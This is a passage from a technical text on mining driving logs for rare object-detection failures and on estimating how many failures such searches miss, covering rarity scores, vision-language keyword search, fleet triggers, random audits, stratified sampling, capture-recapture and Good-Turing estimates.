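The trailer and the half-hidden car could both produce this number. Half-hidden cars are far more common than trailers, so they fill most of the list. An object that all five copies miss has a variance of zero, so it never appears on the list.

Jiang and colleagues at Waymo removed hard objects, which they defined as those that had 200 lidar points or fewer or were at least 50 m away. They used vehicles 7 m or longer as a stand-in for rare vehicles. These made up 2.6% of the tracks in a random selection. Selecting by ensemble variance alone raised the share to 13.7%, and also removing the hard objects raised it to 24.6%.

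This filter makes sense for choosing training data, but it is less suitable for finding failures. A car needs about 80 m to stop from 130 km/h, so missing a vehicle 60 m ahead can be dangerous whether or not more training would help. The team also used the true labels to select tracks on which the detector was wrong or unsure. Training on those tracks helped little because many of the objects were hard. The same selection method could still suit testing, since a search for failures is meant to find the detector's errors.

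### Measuring how unusual an object is

The Waymo team's other method directly estimates how rare each object is. It uses a lidar detector's intermediate feature map, a grid seen from above in which each cell holds numbers describing what is there. The method cuts out the part of the map under each detected box and keeps the highest value of each feature. It then compresses these values to ten numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the objects differ most. Each object becomes a point in a ten-dimensional space, where ordinary cars lie close together and a flatbed trailer lies in a nearly empty region.

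To measure how crowded each region is, the team trained a normalizing flow. This is a neural network that learns a reversible transformation from the real, irregular cloud of points to a standard bell-shaped one, whose density is known at every point. If the flow moves an object from x to z, then

log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det(dz/dx)|.

The last term corrects for how much the transformation stretches or squeezes the space around x. The object's rarity score is −log p(x).

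A one-dimensional example shows how the score behaves. The density of a standard bell curve is 0.399 at its centre and 0.000134 four standard deviations away, so the scores are 0.92 and 8.92 if the stretching adds nothing at either point. The difference of 8 means that the outlying object is in a region about 3,000 times (e⁸) less crowded.

Earlier researchers trained flows directly on image pixels and found that the flows sometimes gave unfamiliar images a higher probability than familiar ones. These flows tend to learn local patterns of colour and texture rather than kinds of object. Using the detector's features avoids much of this problem because the detector has already learned to tell vehicles from their surroundings.

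The flow ranked truck loading ramps, flatbed trailers and a motorcycle underneath a trailer among the rarest objects in Waymo's labelled data. It also ranked some boxes that annotators had drawn incorrectly among the rarest, since a badly placed box has unusual features too. Across all the labelled vehicles, the share that the detectors found fell as rarity increased. Rarity therefore helps predict where a detector will miss things, though most unusual objects still have to be tested one by one.

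### What labelling rare objects gained

The team gave its detector human labels for 10% of the Waymo training recordings and treated the other 90% as unlabelled. Annotators could label up to 1,268 tracks, about 3% of those in the unlabelled part. Starting with the rarest detection, an annotator checked that a real object was there and labelled it in every frame where it appeared. The program then deleted all other detections of the same object and moved on to the next. An offboard model labelled everything else.

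The budget is measured in tracks because annotation tools make labeling one object through a whole recording cheaper than labeling separate frames. The table shows the share of the 1,268 tracks that were vehicles 7 m or longer.

| How the tracks were selected | Share 7 m or longer |
|---|---|
| At random | 2.6% |
| Ensemble variance | 13.7% |
| Ensemble variance, hard objects removed | 24.6% |
| Normalizing flow | 30.6% |
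| Normalizing flow, hard objects removed | 31.9% |

With only automatic labels for the unlabelled recordings, the detector had an average precision of 43.6 on these long vehicles. Adding human labels for the rarest 3% of tracks raised it to about 57.1, a relative gain of 31%. Human labels for all tracks gave 60.2, and labelling 6% of them was enough to match that.

The match depends on how much overlap the scoring requires between predicted and true boxes. The figures above use 50%. At 70%, detectors trained on selected tracks scored between 41.5 and 44.3 on long vehicles, depending on the budget, compared with 45.8 for full human labels. Every detector also did poorly on rare vehicles. Even with all the labels, average precision at 70% overlap was 73.0 for vehicles overall and 17.8 for the rarest 5%. Some of those 5% are annotation mistakes, which no detector should reproduce, but the dataset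 may also contain too few examples of each unusual vehicle to learn from.

Vehicles can be unusual in ways other than length. Selecting the largest predicted boxes improved the detector on long vehicles, but its overall performance was worse than when the flow was used for selection. Pedestrians have no obvious measure of rarity like length, so the team tested on the 5% that the flow rated rarest. Labelling a selected 10% of the remaining pedestrian tracks gave an average precision of 6.0 on this group, compared with 3.8 for a random 10% and 11.1 for full labels. Because the flow both helped choose the training examples and defined the test group, this result does not show whether the method helps with unusual pedestrians whom the flow rates as ordinary.

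Like Fixy, the flow can only score objects that the detector has reported, so an overturned lorry without a box gets no rarity score.

### Describing images in words

A vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, can describe an object that the driving software has missed. In *VLMine* (2024), Ye, Meyer and colleagues, most of them at the robotaxi company Cruise, used one to search Waymo's recordings. The model, LLaVA, described the uncommon or abnormal vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists in each camera image. The language model GPT-3.5 Turbo then reduced each description to keywords, keeping phrases such as "construction truck" together and removing keywords unrelated to road users.

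A program then counts how often each keyword occurs in the collection and ranks every frame by its least common keyword. Suppose a frame has the keywords "car" (50,000 occurrences), "bus" (3,000) and "street sweeper" (4). Ranking by the average count, nearly 17,700, would make the frame look ordinary, but its minimum of 4 puts it near the top of the list.

Ye and colleagues chose not to ask the model which scenes are rare, because its answer would reflect the images it was trained on rather than the fleet's recordings. However, they still prompt it for "uncommon or abnormal" road users, so its training still has some influence on what counts as normal.

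They trained the detector CenterPoint with the same division of Waymo's data, again adding 3% of the unlabelled part. The table gives average precision.

| Selection method | All vehicles | 8 m or longer | 10 m or longer | All pedestrians | 1.4 m or shorter | 1.2 m or shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 62.5 | 27.1 | 16.7 | 66.4 | 15.2 | 10.4 |
| VLMine | 63.0 | 38.0 | 25.2 | 65.2 | 18.7 | 9.6 |
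| Both combined | 62.9 | 39.3 | 25.1 | 65.4 | 21.6 | 11.6 |

Keywords gave much better results on long vehicles but a slightly lower score for pedestrians overall. The comparison does not establish that keywords beat a normalizing flow, because it is unclear whether the baseline was one. Ye and colleagues call it D-REM, which is Jiang and colleagues' name for the flow method, but describe it as an ensemble of five models. The results also do not include a detector trained on a random selection.

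The combination in the last row uses Pareto mining. A frame goes into the first batch unless some other frame scores at least as high on both measures and higher on one. If frame A scores 9 and 2, frame B scores 3 and 8, and frame C scores 2 and 1, then A and B are selected first and C is left for a later batch. Developers therefore don't have to decide how many points of ensemble variance are worth one rare keyword. The ensemble tended to favour large vehicles, while keywords also found small dump trucks and detached trailers of ordinary size.

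The descriptions contain errors. LLaVA mistook a yellow wall for a yellow truck, and in another image it mentioned a badly parked van but not the fire engine. An inaccurate description of a strange object may still help the search find it, because the wrong words are often rare too. LLaVA also tended to invent dogs in busy streets. Ye and colleagues argue that this does little harm, because the language model removes keywords unrelated to road users and an invention that occurs often enough becomes a common keyword. But then the search would probably also miss a real dog running across the road.

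### Searching with written queries

Keyword counts turn up rare things that nobody searched for. Developers who know what they want, such as a car turning left across their vehicle's path in the rain, can write a query instead. *RefAV* tests this with 10,000 queries on 1,000 driving logs. Its best method gives a language model 28 hand-written functions, such as "accelerating" or "changing lanes", which it combines into a short program. The program filters the tracks from an offboard perception model.

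The main score, from 0 to 100, measures how well a method finds the right objects at the right moments. The program-writing method scored 50.1, compared with 17.2 for matching cropped images of each object to the text. Returning every object of the right class, regardless of its action, scored 19.2, slightly better than image matching. With human-labelled tracks, the program-writing method scored 64.8. Perfect perception would therefore have closed less than a third of the gap to 100, and most of the remaining errors came from turning the query into a program.

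The method had a balanced accuracy of 71.8% at deciding whether a log contained the situation at all. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of matching logs that the method accepts and the share of other logs that it rejects, and guessing gives 50%. If both shares were 71.8%, the method would wrongly accept 28.2% of the logs that didn't match. For a rare situation, an accepted log would then be only about 2.5 times as likely to match as one chosen at random.

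Queries about weather or lighting failed because none of the 28 functions covers them. Developers can add functions, but only for conditions they think of. *AutoMine Solution for AV2 2026 Scenario Mining Challenge* (2026) therefore adds functions that use a vision-language model to analyze the images. It also runs each generated program on real logs and uses the results to correct systematic mistakes, such as confusing passing with overtaking. *SMc2f* (2026) narrows its search from coarse to fine. Tracks can still have gaps or switch from one object to another, and queries about movement can't find a pedestrian who has no track.

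### How rare the collected scenes are

Engineers use the term "long tail" for the many kinds of scene that each occur rarely. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched 6,391,012 miles of Waymo driving for such scenes. They used rules based on automatic labels to look for situations such as a cyclist losing control, debris in the vehicle's path or a uniformed person directing traffic, and used Google's Gemini model to look for particular unusual objects. The search returned 6,888 miles, or about 0.1%. Human reviewers kept about 30% of that, leaving 0.03% of the original distance.

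Xu and colleagues give 0.03% as the frequency of long-tail scenes in daily driving, but this is better read as a lower limit. The reviewers found that the search had a precision of 30%, but they did not look at the other 6.38 million miles, so its sensitivity is unknown. If the search found only a fifth of the scenes that the reviewers would have accepted, the true frequency would be about 0.16%. Neither figure measures how often the perception system fails in these scenes.

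In other datasets, "long-tail" includes much more common scenes. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) introduces 1,000 nine-second recordings that include road closures and accidents. It also counts night driving as long-tail because 88% of the recordings were made by day. At 12%, night driving is 400 times as common as the scenes in Waymo's estimate. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) ranks scenes by inverse document frequency, a measure from text search that is usually the logarithm of the total number of documents divided by the number containing a term. In a collection of 100,000 scenes, something present in ten of them would score ln 10,000 ≈ 9.2, and something present in half would score 0.7. The researchers checked the highest-ranked scenes by hand and kept 1,000.

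A search for valuable scenes can miss the failures that developers need to find if value depends on how the vehicle reacts. *nuReasoning* (2026) uses Gemini 3.1 Pro to score 30-second front-camera clips, sampled at one frame per second, from 1 to 10. An unusual element counts as valuable only if it clearly changes what the vehicle does, such as making it brake or swerve. Unusual conditions that do not affect the vehicle's behaviour score 3 or 4. This scoring can therefore exclude a clip in which an automated car overlooks a strange object at the roadside and drives past without reacting.

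### Collecting more examples of a known failure

Once developers have confirmed a failure, they can collect similar scenes from the fleet. Tesla built much of its data collection around this idea. In 2021 it had 221 hand-made triggers running in customers' cars, according to Dynamically Typed. TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don’t need lidar* (2021) reports that the triggers took four months to develop. Many were disagreement triggers, which fired when the camera and radar, or two cameras, gave different results. Others detected situations that engineers expected to be difficult, such as entering or leaving a tunnel, or a car with objects on its roof.

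An audience member asked Karpathy whether software could create the triggers, and he doubted it. He said that general triggers would not match the ways the network actually fails, and that the difficulty of tunnels is "something semantic that you as a person have to intuit". Vision-language models have since made it much easier to find every tunnel in a collection, but someone still has to suspect that tunnels cause trouble, or test the system on enough kinds of scene to find out.

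*Autonomous vehicle training & Tesla's data engine explained*, a second-hand account from the electronics distributor Arrow, describes the whole loop with an example from Tesla's 2019 event. The network had learned to treat a bicycle as a vulnerable road user. It then detected bicycles in the middle of the road, very close to cars, where human drivers saw no cyclist to avoid. Annotators reviewed the clips and found that the bicycles were on car racks.

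Tesla requested more scenes from its fleet with a bicycle on or near a car. Annotators labeled each scene as showing a bicycle on the road, one mounted behind a car, one mounted on top of a car, or none of these. Engineers retrained the network on the new labels and put it back into the cars in shadow mode to look for further errors. According to Dynamically Typed, Tesla also turned wrong predictions into unit tests, small fixed checks that developers can repeat on later versions.

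The new data had to include bicycles on the road as well as mounted ones. If annotators had labelled only mounted bicycles, the network might have learned to ignore any bicycle close to a car. The false alarm would have disappeared, but the system might then have missed a cyclist riding just behind a van.

Tesla used the same approach for stop signs partly hidden by leaves. According to *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign*, engineers noticed that the boxes around these signs flickered. They trained a small detector on the examples they already had and sent it to the fleet, which returned tens of thousands of new images. Such a detector finds signs that resemble the known examples. If a sign is so overgrown that neither this detector nor the main network recognises it, nothing triggers the car to send the image.

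Starting from a confirmed failure also avoids some wasted uploads. Su Qingtao reports in the Chinese trade outlet 42HOW that much of the data returned by comparing the software's decisions with the driver's is useless. If the software would have braked and the driver did not, engineers must trace the decision by hand to learn whether perception or prediction was at fault. With the bicycles mounted on cars, annotators had identified the cause before Tesla asked for more clips.

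### Rare combinations of ordinary things

The woman waiting beside the parked van would not stand out in any of these searches. Pedestrians, vans and dark coats are all common keywords, and her features may lie in the most crowded part of the flow's space. What makes the scene difficult is the combination. Suppose that 5% of clips contain a pedestrian in dark clothes, 10% contain a van parked at the kerb, and 4% were recorded at dusk. If these conditions are independent, all three occur together in

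0.05 × 0.10 × 0.04 = 0.0002,

or one clip in 5,000.

Counting combinations of keywords instead of single keywords does not solve the problem. A vocabulary of 1,000 keywords allows about 166 million sets of three, far more than most collections have clips. Almost any detailed description would contain a set that occurs nowhere else, so every clip would look rare. Developers have to decide which combinations matter, and they usually learn that from failures they have already found.

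### Why a better test score is not a failure rate

A set of clips chosen for rarity gives a distorted picture of the road. Suppose that a detector misses 20% of vehicles 7 m or longer and 1% of all others. In the Waymo experiment, long vehicles made up 32% of the tracks in the best selection and 2.6% of a random one. The miss rates would be

selected tracks: 0.32 × 20% + 0.68 × 1% ≈ 7.1%

random tracks: 0.026 × 20% + 0.974 × 1% ≈ 1.5%.

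If retraining halves the misses among long vehicles, the rate falls by 45% in the selected tracks but by only 17% in the random ones, although the improvement is the same. Neither figure includes objects that the search could not have selected, such as the lorry for which the detector drew no box.

Developers can reweight the clips of objects that the search could select, as with the kerbside recordings, if they know how likely the search was to choose each clip.

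## Estimating the failures that the search missed

The number of failures found depends on where developers searched and how many clips they annotated. A new trigger may double that number even though the perception system has not changed. A search can also miss most of what it is meant to find. According to *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025), automatic searches for labelling mistakes in object-detection datasets missed up to 66% of them.

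The number of failures per annotated clip depends on how the clips were chosen as well as on the detector, so it is not a failure rate either. *Do Not Forget the Obvious* (2026) scores methods of choosing frames by how often a chosen frame shows a risky situation, such as a crowd, in which the detector missed somebody. This score has the same limitation, as does the miss rate among clips chosen for rarity, but it helps a team decide which method makes the best use of its annotation budget.

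A failure rate also has to include failures in clips that no trigger flagged. Developers can estimate the number of these failures by annotating a random sample of those clips.

### A random audit of unflagged clips

Statisticians call this design two-phase sampling. A program first records something easy to compute about every clip, such as whether a trigger flagged it. Annotators then label only some of the clips, each selected with a probability that depends on what the program recorded.

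Each failure found counts as one divided by that chance. If πᵢ is the probability that annotators receive clip i, the estimated total is

Σ 1/πᵢ, summed over the clips in which annotators find a failure.

If a clip has a 1-in-100 chance of being selected for an audit, a failure found in it counts as 100 failures. The failure turns up in only one audit out of 100, so on average it adds one to the estimate. Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published this method, now called inverse-probability weighting, in 1952.

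Suppose that a fleet has recorded 1,000,000 clips. Triggers flag 10,000 of them, and annotators label all 10,000 and find 200 failures. They also label 5,000 clips drawn at random from the 990,000 that no trigger flagged, and find one more. Each flagged clip was certain to be annotated, so its failure counts as 1. Each unflagged clip had a chance of 5,000/990,000, or 1 in 198, so the failure in the audit counts as 198. The estimated total is

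200 × 1 + 1 × 198 = 398.

The estimated failure rate is therefore about one in 2,500 clips. Dividing the 201 failures by the 15,000 annotated clips would give one in 75, which is more than thirty times too high, because two-thirds of those clips were selected by the triggers. The triggers' estimated sensitivity is 200/398, or 50%.

An estimate that depends on a single failure is very uncertain. The number of rare failures in a random sample follows a Poisson distribution. If such audits found 0.025 failures on average, one or more would turn up 2.5% of the time. If they found 5.57 on average, one or fewer would turn up 2.5% of the time. These averages are the ends of the 95% interval, and multiplying them by 198 gives a range of about 5 to 1,100 unflagged failures. The sensitivity is somewhere between

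200/(200 + 1,100) ≈ 15% and 200/(200 + 5) ≈ 98%.

So the audit can't tell the developers whether their triggers catch nearly everything or miss most of it.

Even if an audit of 5,000 clips had found no failures, the result would still have been compatible, by the rule of three, with up to 990,000 × 3/5,000 = 594 unflagged failures, and so with a sensitivity as low as 25%. To show that the triggers catch at least 90% of failures, the developers would have to rule out more than 22 unflagged failures, which would require auditing about 135,000 clips and finding none.

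### The size and design of the audit

The interval's width depends mainly on how many failures the audit finds, not on how many clips it includes. The table continues the example, assuming that one unflagged clip in 5,000 contains a failure and that each audit finds the expected number of failures.

| Clips in the audit | Failures found | Unflagged failures (95% interval) | Sensitivity of the triggers |
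|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1 | 5 to 1,100 | 15% to 98% |
| 20,000 | 4 | 54 to 507 | 28% to 79% |
| 50,000 | 10 | 95 to 364 | 35% to 68% |
| 200,000 | 40 | 141 to 270 | 43% to 59% |

At a minute per clip, the audit of 50,000 clips would take 830 hours and still leave the number of unflagged failures uncertain by a factor of nearly four. Audits are much quicker where errors are common. In *Shadow mode deployments*, nlathia describes a team that ran text classifiers in shadow mode on customers' messages and checked a sample of the logged decisions by hand. The team knew the classifiers' precision and sensitivity within days.

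The estimator also requires every clip to have some chance of selection, because no weight can make up for a chance of zero. If the cars save raw sensor data only when a trigger fires, the unflagged clips no longer exist by the time the audit starts. The cars therefore have to save some clips at random moments. The clip of the woman at the kerb, which no trigger would flag, then has a 1-in-198 chance of reaching an annotator. Lost uploads can still bias the sample. For example, if a car deletes its oldest clips when its storage is full, clips from long journeys will be under-represented.

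Clips from the same drive also share some of the same information. Survey statisticians measure this loss of information with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of clips per drive and r measures how alike they are. With ten clips per drive and r = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 5,000 clips provide about as much information as 2,600 independent ones. Drawing one clip from each of 5,000 drives avoids the problem.

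Annotation errors also matter more in an audit than elsewhere, because one spurious label would add 198 failures to the estimate. Adjudicators should therefore check every failure that the audit finds.

### Sampling risky clips more heavily

Developers can make the audit more efficient by dividing the unflagged clips into groups and annotating a larger share of the clips in groups where they expect failures. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) proposes the same method for finding harmful comments that a platform's filters let through. A classifier sorts the comments into bins by score, and people label a random sample from each bin. A poor classifier makes the estimate less precise but can't bias it, because people decide the labels and the estimate is weighted to correct for the different sampling rates.

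The variance of the combined estimate is

Σ Wₖ² × Vₖ,

where Wₖ is the share of all clips in stratum k and Vₖ is the variance of the failure rate measured there, as *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* (2016) sets out. For rare failures, the variance of the estimated number of failures in a stratum is roughly its number of clips times its number of failures, divided by the number of clips annotated.

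Suppose that 180 of 198 unflagged failures are in the 10,000 clips that came closest to triggering a flag, and the other 18 are spread over the remaining 980,000. For a purely random audit of 5,000 clips, the variance is 990,000 × 198/5,000 ≈ 39,200, which gives a standard deviation of 198. If annotators instead label 1,000 of the near-flagged clips and 4,000 of the rest, the variance is

10,000 × 180/1,000 + 980,000 × 18/4,000 = 6,210,

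and the standard deviation falls to 79. A purely random audit would need about 32,000 clips to do as well.

This split is close to the best one. Under Neyman allocation, each stratum's share of the labels is proportional to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of the outcome within it. Here that would mean about 1,200 labels for the near-flagged clips and 3,800 for the rest. Developers have to guess the failure rates before using the rule, but a bad guess only wastes labels.

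The most likely result of this audit is 18 failures among the near-flagged clips and none among the others. Each failure among the near-flagged clips counts as 10 in the estimate, and a failure among the others would count as 245. The table compares the resulting intervals.

| Audit | Failures found | Unflagged failures (95% interval) | Sensitivity of the triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 clips at random | 1 | 5 to 1,100 | 15% to 98% |
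| 1,000 near-flagged, 4,000 others | 18 and 0 | 107 to 1,030 | 16% to 65% |
| 1,000 near-flagged, 40,000 others | 18 and 0 | 107 to 311 | 39% to 65% |

With the same 5,000 labels, stratification rules out a sensitivity above 65% but hardly changes the lower end of the range. The large stratum could still hold hundreds of failures, because 4,000 clean clips are weak evidence about all 980,000. Lowering the upper limit on unflagged failures requires many more labels in that stratum, where annotators expect to find nothing.

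Averaging a stratified sample without weights can give a misleading overall failure rate. *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2026) compares detectors on 750 images that researchers annotated by hand, 30 from each of 25 driving scenarios. Equal numbers prevent one scenario from dominating the comparison. But a scenario that makes up 0.5% of a fleet's driving would supply 4% of the images, so its errors would count eight times too much towards a fleet-wide rate. Weighting each scenario by its share of driving would correct this. The result still wouldn't be an exact failure rate, because the researchers also spaced the images out in time and usually required a vehicle or pedestrian to be visible.

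### How Waymo estimates the rate of rare events

The intervals in the stratified examples come from a method in Waymo's *Behavioral event detection and rate estimation for autonomous vehicle evaluation* (2023). The company estimates how often per mile its cars do something undesirable, from slowing unnecessarily to colliding. Algorithms flag candidate events in driving logs and simulations, and several tiers of increasingly expert reviewers reject false alarms and pass the rest to the next tier. Waymo often needs an estimate before the reviewers have finished, so it treats the reviewed events as a random sample and weights them.

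For example, the algorithms might flag 1,000 events, of which the first tier has reviewed 500 and passed on 100. If the experts have reviewed 80 of those and confirmed 20, the estimated number of real events is

20 × (100/80) × (1,000/500) = 50.

The uncertainty is harder to calculate, and the event classes that matter most usually have fewer than five to ten events. Waymo's statisticians simulated rare events and built 90% intervals with three methods. Two were standard, a normal approximation and a bootstrap, which repeatedly simulates new data from the estimates. When reviewers had seen only a small share of the candidates, the intervals from these two methods contained the true rate as little as 60% of the time.

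The third method uses a gamma distribution, a skewed curve that suits small counts. The upper limit is calculated as if reviewers had confirmed one more event in the stratum where each event has the largest weight, which is why it was so high for the 4,000 clean clips above. The gamma intervals contained the true rate about 97% of the time for rare events, but were up to three times as wide as the bootstrap intervals. A developer deciding whether software is safe enough to release should accept the extra width, because an interval that is too narrow makes the software look better tested than it is.

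Waymo's calculation assumes that the algorithms flag every real event and that the reviewers are always right. The estimate therefore covers only events that the algorithms can flag, and the statisticians acknowledge that the algorithms' sensitivity is hard to measure. A random audit would also cover the events that the algorithms can't flag, but with the wide intervals shown above.

### Letting models choose and pre-label the clips

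Developers can also give every clip its own chance of selection, instead of using a few strata. *Active Testing* (2021) introduced this approach for machine-learning models in general. A second model predicts the tested model's error on each example, and examples with larger predicted errors are more likely to go to annotators. An unweighted average of the results would be biased, as in the example with 15,000 clips. Farquhar and colleagues showed this bias and devised weights that remove it, according to *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025).

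In theory, each clip's chance of selection should be proportional to its actual error, but nobody knows the error before annotating the clip. If the second model classifies a clip as harmless with high confidence, the clip's chance of selection may be close to zero. Practitioners therefore select a small share of the clips uniformly at random. Suppose that a tenth of the 5,000 labels go to clips chosen this way from 990,000. A failure in a clip that the second model classified as harmless then counts as up to 1,980 failures, ten times its weight in the plain random audit. Such misclassifications are quite likely when developers are looking for failures they do not understand.

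*Low-Shot Validation* (2021) applies weighted selection to rare categories when the labelling budget is very small. It notes that most alternatives need hundreds or thousands of labels to work.

Machine-made labels can also reduce the uncertainty. Suppose an offboard model has processed every clip and disagrees with the onboard model in 0.05% of them. Treating each disagreement as a failure would be risky. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) tested the equivalent, treating a model's predictions as correct, on several real tasks, and the resulting interval missed the true value in every one.

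A safer method uses annotation to measure the offboard model's error. In a random audit of 50,000 clips, 25 disagreements would be expected. Suppose that there are 30 by chance, and that annotators find 22 failures. The estimate is

0.05% + (22 − 30)/50,000 = 0.034%.

The uncorrected estimate is 22/50,000, or 0.044%. The correction lowers it because the sample happened to contain too many clips with disagreements, and probably too many failures as well.

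Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, combine this correction with weighted selection. For each annotated example they replace the error ℓ with

ℓ − λ × (ℓ̃ − R̃),

where ℓ̃ is the error according to the machine-made label, R̃ is the average of ℓ̃ over all examples, and λ sets the strength of the correction. The estimate remains unbiased for any fixed λ, because the subtracted term averages zero. With the best λ, the variance falls by a factor of 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the uncorrected estimate and the correction. They also change the selection, favouring examples on which the machine-made label is likely to be wrong about the error. In tests on tables of data and image classification, their method gave narrower intervals with fewer labels than earlier ones.

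They did not test it on driving, and rare failures are a difficult case. When failures are rare and the audit is random, ρ is roughly the square root of the offboard model's sensitivity times its precision. If both are 60%, ρ is 0.6 and the variance falls by 36%, about the same reduction as collecting 50% more labels. If the precision is 1%, the variance falls by less than 1%. An offboard model is therefore useful only if a substantial share of its disagreements with the onboard model are real failures.

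Another approach uses the triggers' known error rates and needs no new labels. If a trigger has a sensitivity s and a false-alarm rate f, and flags a share q of all clips, the share of clips with failures is

p = (q − f)/(s − f).

*Recovering Hidden Wildlife--Vehicle Collisions from Existing Crash Data* (2026), which estimates how many crash reports fail to record that an animal was involved, traces this adjustment to Forman (2008). Forman found that the adjustment could recover the share of rare cases even with an inaccurate classifier. But for very rare failures, f must be known almost exactly. With s = 90%, f = 1% and q = 1.02%, the formula gives 0.022%. If f is really 1.01%, the answer is half that. Measuring f with a standard error of 0.01 percentage points would take nearly a million annotated clips, so it is better to use the labels for a direct audit.

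### Comparing what two searches found

Developers who have run two different searches can estimate the total from the overlap. Suppose that a search based on tracking finds 200 failures, a search based on unusual keywords finds 150, and 60 failures are on both lists. The keyword search found 60 of the 200 failures on the other list, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all failures, the total is 150/0.30 = 500. In general,

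N = n₁ × n₂/n₁₂,

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers that the searches found and n₁₂ is the overlap. The searches found 200 + 150 − 60 = 290 different failures between them, which leaves 210 undiscovered.

Frederick Lincoln described the calculation in 1930 as a way to count animals. Biologists catch and mark some animals, release them, and count the marked animals in a later catch, so the method is called capture-recapture. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) mentions that engineers also use it to estimate the number of faults in large software systems. The method doesn't require a random audit, but developers need a consistent rule for deciding when two searches have found the same failure.

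With these numbers, the usual 95% interval is about 420 to 580. This interval covers only chance variation, although it looks far more precise than the audit's estimate. The calculation assumes that each failure is equally likely to be found and that finding it in one search does not make it more likely to be found in the other.

Suppose there are really 1,000 failures. Half of them leave some trace in the data, such as a track that breaks off, and the other half are objects that no model ever reports. Among the 500 that leave a trace, the two searches independently find 40% and 30%. They then find 200 and 150 failures, with an overlap of

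500 × 0.40 × 0.30 = 60.

The formula again gives 500, but the real total is 1,000. Independent searches would have found only 30 failures in common. Positive correlation doubles that overlap and so halves the estimate.

The camera and lidar results of Cao and colleagues make it possible to test the method on real detections, because human labels give the true number of objects. From the shares found only by lidar, only by the camera and by both, capture-recapture estimates the share that both missed as

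22.4% × 8.6%/37.8% ≈ 5.1%.

The true share was 31.2%, six times the estimate. Applying the method to each distance range separately does not solve the problem. Beyond 50 m, the estimate is about 3.5%, while the true share was 58.3%. Distant objects still differ in how many lidar points they return and how much of them is hidden, and those differences affect both detectors.

Camera and lidar are about as different as two detection sources can be, so two searches that use similar models could do even worse. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, found that even networks built to differ made errors with a correlation close to 0.60. The capture-recapture estimate is therefore best used as a rough lower limit on the total number of failures. But it can be too high if the searches look for different things, such as when one covers only daytime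 clips and the other mostly night-time ones.

A random audit solves the independence problem. If annotators label clips drawn at random from the whole collection, the share of the failures they find that the triggers also flagged is an unbiased estimate of the triggers' sensitivity. The drawback is that such an audit finds few failures.

### Failure types that nobody has seen

An audit estimates how many failures remain but does not describe them. Developers also want to know how often the next failure will be of a type they have never seen, such as the first overturned lorry. A simple estimate is

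f₁/n,

where n is the number of failures found so far and f₁ is the number of types that have occurred exactly once. If annotators sort 200 failures into types and 12 types contain a single failure, the estimate is 12/200, or 6%.

The estimate works because types seen once are only slightly more common than types not yet seen. If type i accounts for a share pᵢ of failures, the chance that the next failure is of a new type is on average

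Σ pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ,

and the average value of f₁/n is

Σ pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹.

The two differ only by one factor of 1 − pᵢ, which is close to 1 for rare types. The mathematician I. J. Good published the method in 1953. According to *STADS* (2018), a study of software testing, Good credited it to Alan Turing's wartime work on the Enigma codes.

*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the average squared error of the Good-Turing estimate is at most about 0.62/n for n failures. With 200 failures, the typical error is up to 5.6 percentage points, nearly as large as the estimate of 6%. The formula also gives only the combined share of the unseen types, so the 6% could consist of three types or three hundred.

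The 200 failures have to be a random sample of the failures that developers care about. If they all came from triggers, the 6% applies only to the next failure that those triggers flag, and excludes types they can't detect. Applying the formula to clips from the random audit avoids this problem. If one failure type appears once in 5,000 clips, the estimated chance that the next unflagged clip will show a new type is about 1 in 5,000, although an estimate from a single case is very uncertain.

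Software testers also use Good-Turing estimation when they have found no failures. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) treats each kind of behaviour that a test produces as a species and an error as a species not yet seen. The chance that the next test reveals an error can't be larger than the chance that it reveals anything new. If 1,000 random driving clips contain no failures and 20 situations that each occur only once, the estimated limit on the failure rate is 20/1,000, or 2%. For independent clips, the rule of three gives a lower limit of 0.3%, so Good-Turing adds little unless almost no situations occur only once.

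Fixing the failure types that developers find may barely reduce the failure rate if there are very many rare ones. Suppose 10,000 types each affect one clip in ten million, so that together they affect one clip in 1,000. In a million clips, developers would see each type with a probability of about 10%, so fixing everything they saw would leave about 90% of the failures. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that with a distribution like this, finding enough unknown hazards to justify high confidence may be too expensive.

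### Coverage of driving scenarios

Engineers can apply the same reasoning to types of driving scene instead of types of failure, but the result depends heavily on how finely they divide the scenes. If "pedestrian near the road" is one category, a large collection will have many examples of it and the unseen share will look close to zero. If each combination of clothing, lighting, weather and parked vehicles is a category, nearly every scene will be unique, as with sets of keywords, and f₁/n will be close to 100%.

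Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, show this effect with motion sensors worn on the body. They measure the share of operation that falls in categories with fewer than a set number of examples. Dividing 1,533 recordings by activity alone gave 14 categories. Adding the sensor's tilt raised this to 44, and adding the intensity of movement raised it to 78. The poorly covered share rose with each step. With still finer categories, about 95% of operation fell in categories with fewer than five examples. They present the measure as a Good-Turing method, but their reported results use observed frequencies, which assign a probability of zero to anything unseen. The 95% therefore does not account for operation in categories with no examples.

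Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, studied coverage in highD, the drone recordings of German motorways. They used a neural network to group three-second scenes by the positions and speeds of up to nine vehicles. They then used the coupon collector's problem (how many random draws it takes to collect every item in a set) rather than Good-Turing. They added an imaginary category with a chosen frequency and simulated how many scenes it would take to see every category with 95% certainty.

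| Frequency of the new category | 64 categories | 128 categories | 253 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,853 | 29,986 | 35,773 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,544 | 35,549 | 39,144 |
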